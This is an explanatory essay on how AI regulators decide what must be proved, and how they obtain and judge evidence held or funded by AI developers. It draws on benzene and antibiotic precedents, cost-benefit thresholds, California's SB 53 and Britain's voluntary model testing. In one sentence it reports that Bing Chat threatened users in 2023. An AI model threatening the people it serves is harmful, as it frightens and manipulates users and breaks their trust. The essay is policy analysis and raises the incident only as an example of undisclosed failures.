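# How Regulators Weigh Disputed and Company-Funded Evidence About Large-Scale AI Harms

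## What regulators decide and why the evidence comes from the companies

AI regulators are public bodies that apply statutes to the companies that build, sell or use AI systems. Part of their work is ordinary consumer protection. The harder part is dealing with large-scale harm, which can be small injuries repeated across millions of users or a single disaster. To act against such harm, a regulator has to establish facts about a technology that it did not build and often cannot run. Most of the relevant tests, data and studies come from the companies it regulates, and qualified people disagree about what this evidence shows. Regulators of pesticides, reactors and workplace chemicals have faced the same problem for decades, and AI regulators are largely inheriting their procedures.

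In the spring of 2026, officials in Washington reacted to a company's account of its own product. In April, Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, announced that it was limiting the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement alarmed the officials and helped lead the White House to reverse course and begin backing some safety measures.

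### Rules, cases and the record

In a *rulemaking*, a regulator sets a requirement for everyone in a class, such as requiring every developer above a certain size to test its models for hacking ability before release. In an *adjudication*, it decides a particular case, such as whether a company may release a model or whether it broke the testing rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual American sequence for a rule. The agency publishes a proposal, invites comments from anyone in writing or at public hearings, and must consider them before it issues the final text. An adjudication is instead limited to parties, and the company involved learns the case against it and answers with its own evidence.

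Two tax disputes from Denver show why American law gives a company more procedural protection in an adjudication than in a rulemaking. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the city had to let particular landowners argue and offer proof before charging them for paving their street. Seven years later the Court refused a hearing to an owner who objected to a 40 percent increase in the valuation of all the city's property, because hearing everyone affected by such a broad decision would be impractical. The choice between making a rule and deciding a case also changes the evidence that a regulator needs. A rule requires facts about a whole class of models, including some that do not exist yet, while most of the facts needed for a case concern one model at one date, and the company may hold nearly all of them.

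In US federal agencies, staff (scientists, engineers, economists, lawyers) gather the evidence, draft rules and investigate companies. If a case goes to a formal hearing, some of those staff argue one side before an adjudicator, usually an administrative law judge, who hears the witnesses, finds the facts and issues or proposes a decision. Staff who investigated or argued the case may not privately advise the adjudicator on it. The agency's head, who may be one official or a board of commissioners, makes the agency's final decision and can depart from the adjudicator's findings. The losing side may then challenge the decision in court. The reviewing judges check whether the agency had the legal power to act, followed the required procedure and gave reasons that its evidence supports, but they do not redo the agency's tests. In most rulemakings, staff draft the rule and the agency's head signs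 it without any hearing before an adjudicator.

The court examines the *record*, the body of evidence and argument on which the decision must rest. After a formal hearing, the record contains only the transcript, exhibits and filings. In a rulemaking, it is looser and includes the proposal, the studies behind it, the comments and the agency's own analysis. Courts normally consider only what the agency had when it decided, so a test result that a company never shared cannot help either side, however strong it is. Agencies write with the court in mind. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments to build a record they can defend, while keeping their freedom over policy.

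### The evidence and who holds it

An AI regulator's record may contain six kinds of evidence, and they depend on the company to very different degrees.

| Kind of evidence | What it is | What it needs from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Company evaluation | A test that the developer runs on its own model, for example of whether the model can break into a computer network | Everything: the company picks the test, runs it and keeps the raw results |
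| Published model report | The document that a developer issues with a new model, often under the name "system card" | The content: the company chooses what to print |
| Incident report | An account of something that went wrong in testing or use | The logs, and often the first word that anything happened |
| Outside test | An evaluation by a government institute, an auditor or a research group | Access: which version, for how long, with which safeguards on |
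| Academic study | Research by university scientists | Little for a model on public release, a great deal for unreleased models or data on use |
| Expert forecast | Informed people's estimate of how likely some future event is | Nothing formal, though many of the best-informed people work for developers or used to |

Regulators depend on developers for evidence because developers have what is needed to produce it. A developer has the model itself, including versions that it has not released and may never release. It has the computing power to run the model thousands of times, which a serious test can require. It holds the usage logs, often the only direct record of what people do with the system, and it employs many of the people who know how the model behaves. Researchers who study regulatory capture, the process by which regulated firms bend rules to their own benefit, add that company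 money also reaches people outside the firm. Tran and colleagues summarise the work of these researchers, who draw on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels and argue that AI firms concentrate control over data and computing power, fund academic research and sponsor academic events.

In their own analysis of 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, businesses did not supply more technical information than other commenters or cite formal literature at higher rates. This is some evidence against the fear that companies get their way by overwhelming regulators with information. It does not address who can produce the research in the first place.

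People who call evidence "industry-sponsored" may mean that a company did the work itself, paid someone else to do it, or only gave researchers access on terms it set. All three occur under US federal arrangements in late 2026. Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies have promised, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire external auditors, both by 31 December. The internal team's findings will be the company's own work, and the auditor's will be work the company paid for. Government testers aren't paid by the companies, but they see a new model early only if its developer volunteers it.

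"Company-funded evidence", in the wide sense, includes a company's own tests, research it pays for, and research that depends on access it grants, and regulators need to check each differently. For a company's own test, a regulator wants the raw results and the means to run the test again. For paid research, it needs to read the contract closely to see who chose the question and who could have stopped publication. For research that depended on access, it needs to know which version of the model the researchers saw, for how many days, and what they agreed not to disclose. A university scientist with no industry money can still depend on a company for access, and a disclosure form that asks only about funding will miss this.

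### Harm that leaves statistics and harm that may not

*Hazard* is the capacity to cause harm. *Risk* also includes how likely and how large the harm is under actual conditions. A model's ability to exploit software flaws is a hazard. The risk depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards work, how fast defenders repair the flaws and what the vulnerable machines control.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new findings about cryptography, the mathematics that protects data, and officials responded in the first week of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that a White House task force and six AI companies repeated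 the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both positions can be right. A newly found weakness is reason enough to start replacing a standard, which takes time, even if nobody can yet exploit it on a large scale. But the reassurance is a claim about risk and needs much more evidence than the call to upgrade, and the companies that repeated it included the two that had made the discoveries.

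How a regulator can get from hazard to risk depends above all on whether the harm has already happened often enough to count. Suppose software that screens job applicants for thousands of employers passes 20 percent of 50,000 applicants from one group and 17 percent of 50,000 from another. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than half a percentage point between groups of that size, so the three-point gap is real. The company may dispute its cause and may hold the only complete set of counts, but the harm can still be measured. This kind of harm is *widespread*, meaning that each injury is limited but there are enough of them to show up in statistics.

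There may be no data on a catastrophe until it happens. Suppose that someone uses a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) to shut down a region's electricity for weeks. Regulators can infer little about the risk of such an attack from the fact that none has happened yet. If attacks came at random at an average rate of one a year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of three years without one. At an average of one every ten years, the chance would be about 74 percent. These figures also assume a steady rate, but the rate may change as developers replace the models. Regulators who want to act before a disaster therefore have to reason from substitutes for statistics: tests of what a model can do, near misses, forecasts, and safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe.

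Older regulators offer more help with the first sort of harm than with the second. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) searched all US federal agencies for useful comparisons. The Environmental Protection Agency ranked in the top 5 percent on each of five measures, including the use of risk assessments and attention to uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the office that licenses commercial space launches also scored highly overall. The search was meant to find candidates for closer study, not to endorse their methods. The researchers also tried to measure attention to low-probability, high-consequence risks by counting related terms in federal regulations, but they could not get valid results and dropped this sixth measure. That does not prove such rules are scarce, and people they interviewed pointed to environmental rules on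 highly uncertain or infrequent risks, such as those on pollutants that may cause cancer. However, regulators can count cases of a rare cancer among millions of exposed people, while a first catastrophe would give them no earlier cases to study.

### Who holds power over frontier models in December 2026

The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models and has been able to fine them since August 2026. California and New York have passed laws regulating frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, and state officials enforce them. The United Kingdom has no regulator with powers specific to frontier models, but its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers. The US federal government has no law requiring licenses for frontier models and relies on voluntary arrangements run largely from the White House.

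Those federal arrangements date from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It allows for government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified process that measures their hacking abilities, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but kept it from the public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, and it was still unpublished in mid-October.

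On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary standards described as "morally binding" in a quotation in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that in October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force soon told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it agreed on the first deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Besides the commitments on internal teams and auditors, the companies are to announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December and have minimum internal standards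 in place by 31 January 2027. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

Observers describe this system in opposite ways. The Associated Press reporter Garance Burke, in KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, judged in October that the country was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, described it as, in effect, a licensing system. These views may conflict less than they seem to, since a government can lack the legal power to block a model and still make a company reluctant to release one. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell how much the government discourages releases this way. The review is also not a rulemaking or an adjudication in the ordinary sense. It has produced no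 public proposal or published findings, so a court would have little record to examine.

Testers who take no company money can still face pressure from the government. The Commerce Department houses a centre for AI standards, CAISSI, as an independent division. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had received requests to report informally to a White House office.

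Three bills before Congress would create a regulator with binding powers. Hashim and colleagues describe a common design in which a new body in the Commerce Department sets up an evaluation regime and the government can block dangerous models. The bills differ on who produces the evidence. Under the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations instead. MONITOR would require approval before each release, while FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, a long wait in this field, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

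Regulators follow roughly the same steps whichever body holds the power. The regulator first decides what must be proved, which side must prove it, and to what standard. It then obtains the evidence, by demand if the statute allows and by agreement if not, and judges how far to trust studies that the company ran or paid for. Next, it takes written comments and expert advice. In a contested case, an adjudicator may hold a hearing where each side can question the other's witnesses. The regulator then writes its decision, knowing that the losing side may challenge it in court.

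## Settling what must be proved, by whom, and how surely

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient, and it often decides a case before anyone reads a study. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that nobody has tested for its ability to attack water systems. The developer can release it if the law lets companies sell until a regulator proves danger, but not if the company must prove safety first.

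The *standard of proof*, meaning how sure the decision-maker must be, starts to matter once some evidence exists. Suppose that, after tests, the regulator believes there is a 30 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and so a 70 percent chance that it is safe. The company wins whether the regulator must show that the model is more likely dangerous than not or the company must show that it is more likely safe than not. In this case, moving the burden to the company changes the result only if the standard rises too, for example to 95 percent confidence that the model is safe. US law on pesticide residues in food sets a high standard of this kind by requiring a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a permitted level.

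The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. A company that must prove its product safe will pay for studies, though it will badly want them to find the product safe, while one that can sell until someone proves danger may prefer not to know. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes published legal advice that warns companies about engineers who describe hazards in emails, because an opposing lawyer can later show those emails to a jury.

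### Proof before sale or proof before a ban

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and, since 1962, that it works. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes such laws as treating products as dangerous until businesses do the scientific work to show otherwise. Pesticide makers must also register a product before selling it, and they keep the burden of proving it safe afterwards. Justice John Paul Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, noted that Congress had deliberately made manufacturers establish the continued safety of their pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency can therefore suspend a registration without first proving the product unsafe.

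Workplace chemicals are regulated the opposite way. Employers may generally use a chemical until the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues a rule about it, and OSHA has to justify the rule.

The EU AI Act uses both approaches. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) outlines how the Act treats "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The company thus bears the burden of proof, but because an outside body takes part only in some cases, the company often also decides whether it has met that burden. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires providers to assess and reduce serious risks but not to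 get approval before release. To fine a provider, the Commission must establish that the provider broke a duty.

California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, also puts the burden of proving a violation on the state. That can be much easier than proving that a model is dangerous, since an official may only need to show that a company missed a deadline or departed from its own plan. But a company can meet every such duty and still release a dangerous model. Of the bills before Congress, the MONITOR Act comes closest to drug law because it would require approval.

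### The benzene limit

Benzene is a liquid found in motor fuel and used to make solvents, detergents and pesticides. By the late 1970s there was little doubt that it could cause leukaemia in workers who breathed a lot of it. In 1978 OSHA cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Its general policy on substances that cause cancer was to assume that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. When OSHA published the proposal, it therefore asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

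The evidence about 10 ppm was thin. OSHA had first relied on a government study of two Ohio factories, but later conceded that it did not show leukaemia at low exposures. The remaining evidence was a Dow Chemical study, in which researchers counted three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2. The three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. The probability of three or more such deaths by chance alone was about 1 in 900. But the researchers declined to treat the result as proof, because all three workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals and there were no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure.

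An industry witness testified that, even on cautious assumptions, existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate, replying that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely and that it had to choose the most protective level. OSHA estimated that the rule would require $266 million in capital spending and reduce exposure for 35,000 workers.

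Five of the nine Supreme Court justices voted against the new limit, but no opinion had full majority support. Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which had the most support among those five. He read the statute as letting OSHA act only against a "significant risk", since a workplace can be safe without being free of risk. OSHA had proved that benzene was a hazard but had never found that exposure at 10 ppm posed a significant risk. Stevens said OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not, and could not leave industry to prove that a safe level existed.

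Stevens used two hypothetical risks to illustrate what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2 percent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant and act to reduce it. Stevens left the agency to choose a point within this millionfold range and accepted that the choice would rest largely on policy. Only three justices, including Stevens, supported the part of the opinion containing these examples and the burden of proof, but OSHA has since used one in a thousand as a working benchmark.

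The industry witness's estimate was not far from that benchmark. Two deaths every six years comes to 15 over a working life of 45 years, or one death for every 2,000 workers if the same 30,000 people stayed in their jobs throughout. OSHA might have defended its limit with a finding based on figures like these. Stevens explicitly declined to say what findings the evidence could support, and ruled only on those OSHA had made.

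Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three other justices, objected that an agency with poor data would have to wait for deaths or "deceive the public" with a finding that meant little. Stevens answered that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it could require medical checks for workers exposed below the legal limit to learn whether the limit was too high. In 1987, nine years after its first attempt, OSHA brought back the 1 ppm limit with a numerical estimate of the risk.

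Later, the significant-risk test also held up action on a hazard that experts agreed about. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, all the medical experts accepted that dust in cottonseed oil mills had biological effects similar to those of dust in cotton textile mills, and they unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers. The Secretary of Labor still found too little evidence that the dust posed a significant risk and that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce it.

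An AI regulator under a statute like OSHA's would have less evidence than OSHA had on benzene. OSHA's record contained exposure measurements, worker counts and deaths. Tests can show that a frontier model is a hazard, but there is no measure of exposure, like parts per million for benzene, that regulators could use to estimate how many people a release will hurt.

### Precaution and the Pfizer case

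The *precautionary principle* allows European regulators to take protective measures before scientists have settled how real or serious a risk is. It has no universally accepted definition, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), and most experts agree that it does not itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof. A leading EU case on the principle's limits concerned antibiotics in animal feed.

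For years farmers had added low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin. The fear was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and to related drugs used in human medicine, and that the resistance would spread to people. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts how Denmark banned virginiamycin. The Danish report behind the ban acknowledged that there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors were not yet using the related drugs. In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It advised that a full risk assessment would have to wait for measurements of how much resistance came from livestock. In December the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics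 anyway.

Pfizer sued and lost in September 2002. The EU's Court of First Instance accepted that the Council had enough evidence, including three studies that supported a link between the additive and resistance in people. Doctors and scientists had observed antibiotic resistance worldwide, and it was virtually irreversible once it developed. An experiment on live rats, which Denmark submitted after the committee gave its opinion, added evidence that resistance could pass from animals to humans. According to the court's press release, printed in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the World Health Organization and other specialist bodies had already recommended ending the practice, at once or gradually. The evidence did not establish how many patients would suffer, but the court did not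 require the Council to wait until it did.

The court also held that an authority may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". No one can prove that a product carries zero risk, so if conjecture were enough, an authority could ban anything. The authority must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, from independent experts whose work is open to view. Elected governments may overrule those experts, because how much risk a society will accept is a political decision. But they must give reasons at least as scientifically rigorous as the advice they reject.

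The court was fairly relaxed in applying these conditions. The committee had dismissed the rat study without giving reasons. The court did not count this as a scientific opinion, yet it excused the Council from seeking a proper one. It also upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics, although the committee had given no opinion on that product. A commentary on the judgments, *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court in First Instance*, criticises this leniency. But the EU courts do not always uphold precautionary measures. In November 2002 the same court annulled decisions withdrawing medicines from sale, partly because the Commission had not met the legal condition for withdrawal (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00*).

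The benzene and Pfizer rulings had different outcomes, but both courts rejected zero risk as the test and left the acceptable level of risk to policymakers. They differed over how firmly the regulator must establish that the risk exists. The EU judges looked for adequate scientific support, while Stevens wanted a finding that a significant risk was more likely than not. The Council might have struggled to make that finding about virginiamycin, because its own scientific committee was asking for basic measurements.

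US and EU courts also differed on whether a rule could apply while it was being challenged. In 1977 a US appeals court blocked OSHA's emergency benzene limit two days before it was due to take effect. In 1999 the president of the EU court refused to suspend the antibiotics ban during the case, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Orders of the President of the Court of First Instance* (1999). A case can take years, so an interim order may matter almost as much as the final judgment, especially for an AI model that its developer will soon replace.

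### How likely a disaster must be before a rule pays

Neither ruling gives a regulator a number for a rare disaster, but a simple calculation can. Suppose that a rule costs *C* and would prevent a share *r* of a loss *L*. If the loss has probability *p* over the life of the rule, the expected saving is *p* × *r* × *L*. The rule pays for itself when that is more than *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

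Suppose a testing rule costs $2 billion and would prevent 40 percent of the expected damage from a $1 trillion disaster, or $400 billion. On these figures, the rule is worth having if the disaster has more than a 0.5 percent chance ($2 billion divided by $400 billion) of happening while the rule is in force. This threshold rises with the cost of the rule and falls as the loss grows or the rule becomes more effective.

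| Change to the example | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.5% |
| The rule costs $4 billion | 1% |
| The rule prevents only 10% of the loss | 2% |
| The loss is $100 billion | 5% |
| The loss is $10 trillion | 0.05% |

A regulator that must prove its case on the "more likely than not" standard has to show that the risk of disaster is more likely than not to be large enough to justify the rule. A risk well under 1 percent may be enough, so the regulator doesn't have to show that the disaster itself is more likely than not. But the standard can still block a rule that the average risk would justify. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a particular theory of how AI could cause a disaster is right. If it is right, the probability of disaster is 5 percent, and if it is wrong, the probability is zero. The average is 1 percent, twice the threshold, so the rule is justified.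 Yet the regulator cannot prove that the risk is more likely than not to exceed the threshold, because there is an 80 percent chance that there is no risk.

The law does not always require regulators to weigh costs against benefits. Stevens left open whether OSHA must do so, and a year later, in a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the statute did not require it for toxic substances.

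The formula works less well for irreversible losses because it assumes that the regulator decides only once, based on what it knows today. If the probability of the $1 trillion disaster is 0.3 percent, which is below the threshold, imposing the rule now would save $1.2 billion on average and cost $2 billion, for a net loss of $800 million. But suppose that a short delay for testing would cost $200 million and reveal whether this is the one case in ten where the probability is 3 percent or one of the nine where it is zero. The regulator could then impose the rule only in the dangerous case, where it would save $12 billion on average and cost $2 billion. Across all ten cases, the average gain would be $800 million after subtracting the cost of the delay. This gain depends on holding the model back during the tests, which is impossible if the developer has already published its weights, the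 numbers needed to run it, because nobody can recall every copy.

Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *option value*. The legal research group LawAI raised it in comments on a proposed revision of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance to agencies on weighing costs and benefits. LawAI asked for fuller instructions on irreversible outcomes and on uncertainty about analysts' models, and wanted agencies to count possible catastrophes, even very unlikely ones. The White House adopted a revised circular in 2023, but President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025.

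The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Suppose informed people put the cost of the testing rule anywhere from $1 billion to $4 billion, the share of the loss it prevents from 10 to 60 percent, and the loss from $300 billion to $3 trillion. The threshold then runs from about 0.06 percent to 13 percent, and estimates of the probability may vary just as widely. If someone includes human extinction and gives it a vast monetary value, the threshold falls so close to zero that almost any rule passes. Costs are hard to estimate partly because a rule that delays a model able to find software flaws also delays the people who would use it to repair them. With inputs this uncertain, the formula can't settle whether to act, but it can help the parties identify which estimates they disagree about.

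### Waiting for evidence or making rules to get it

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that the risks used to justify "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. They proposed research on *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and a plan for matching policies to different conditions in society. The case for this approach is that an agency may otherwise burden useful technology to prevent harm that was never likely, or that people could cause just as easily with a search engine. They also called for incident reporting, evaluation and monitoring in the meantime, but did not say what part regulators should play.

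In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California frontier-AI bill, SB 1047, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their book *AI Snake Oil*, calling it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

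Casper and colleagues reply that demanding strong evidence can block the rules that would produce it. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed by what companies disclose and what researchers find easy to measure. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. They also point to tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent years calling for more research while resisting regulation. Finally, they complain that five of the *Path* article's 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't prove it wrong.

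Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI systems, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues concede that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. They list 15 policies that would generate information, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one.

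The two groups are closer on this point than their papers' titles suggest. Both want more reporting and see a case for caution before heavy restrictions. Casper and colleagues have the better argument about basic reporting duties, because a company already holds most of the information, reporting it usually costs little, and regulators won't get it by waiting. The evidence can also change quickly. In May 2025 the California committee called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic. Less than a year later, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview.

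Acting too early has drawbacks that Casper and colleagues treat lightly. They defend rules that apply to models above a certain cost or amount of computing power, and call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". But they accept that these thresholds can be poor proxies for danger, and a threshold written into statute may outlast the technology it was meant for. A uniform requirement can also affect industries unevenly, as the benzene rule did. Its first-year cost was about $1,390 for each protected worker in rubber manufacturing and $82,000 for each one in the benzene-producing part of oil refining, and the rule excluded more than 795,000 petrol station workers.

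The European Commission's 2000 guidance offers one way to limit such mistakes. Under it, precautionary measures should be open to revision as the science develops, and they can make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. The antibiotics ban formally followed this pattern, since the Council described it as an interim measure open to reconsideration after further investigation.

A duty to test a model before release is harder to classify. It is a process rule by Casper and colleagues' definition, and it would produce the kind of evidence they want. But if the tests take three months, they delay the developer as long as a three-month ban would. If the regulator can then refuse permission, the developer also has to prove its case before it can sell the model.

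## Obtaining the evidence that companies hold

Once a regulator knows which facts it needs, it has to get them from a company that may prefer to keep them private. The least forceful method is to read what the company publishes. A regulator may also test a model at the company's invitation, require incident reports, send formal questions, or demand access to the model. Employees sometimes disclose information that none of these methods uncovers. A company can comply with most of these demands while revealing little, so a regulator needs to understand the limits of each.

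### Published reports

California relies mainly on requiring companies to publish information. Its SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law designed for potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with similar laws that New York and Illinois now have.

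According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, these large developers must publish a yearly framework explaining how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks. A developer must also issue a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The largest companies must include the results of their risk assessments in that report and disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

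A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework, and a vague promise is harder to break. A promise to "assess cyber risks before release" commits a developer to far less than a promise to run 200 named hacking tasks and hold back any model that completes more than 20. The law also lets companies black out trade secrets and details that could endanger security.

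An accurate test report can still mislead. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a test network each time it tries. A developer that runs the test once will probably see the model fail, and can truthfully report that. But an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once. A regulator therefore needs to know how many times the developer ran the test, and summaries often leave that out.

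The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The report bases its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify". In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to applying this idea. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) calls the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence an "evidence dilemma". SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

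The law's weak point is verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is largely true of the law as California passed it. Officials can collect reports and sue over false statements, but SB 53 does not let them test a model. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to build up its capacity for evaluation.

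California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. His office has since recommended going further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, recommends that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. If adopted, these recommendations would move California a long way from trusting companies to set their own terms.

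The Carnegie report discloses several contributors' later jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California Report, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Two other authors moved to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and one to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. A later job is weaker evidence of bias than payment for the work, although readers cannot tell when the contributors began discussing those jobs. The disclosure is most relevant to the report's premise that companies should design their own safety practices, because that premise suits Anthropic and OpenAI.

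### Testing by invitation

A government that runs its own tests does not have to depend on what a company publishes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. But AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so developers decide whether it gets one, which version it gets and how long it has to test it. A company could deliver a model a few days before launch, too late for tests that take weeks, and still announce that the government had tested it.

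In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review the models before AISI did. British law did not change in the meantime, but a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that by 11 October the administration had changed its mind and companies could again share models with Britain without displeasing Washington.

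A month later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee criticised this dependence in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised AISI's expertise but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. It warned that, under a voluntary system, companies need not show AISI a model before launch, tell anyone about incidents, or act when AISI disagrees with them about a model's safety. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including no legal powers for model access, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to halt a deployment.

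The government has until mid-January 2027, two months after publication, to reply to the committee's report. Before the report was published, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the committee's chair in a letter of 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). But in a BBC interview on 6 December, covered in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, and that Britain could cut itself off from foreign technology by adopting rules alone.

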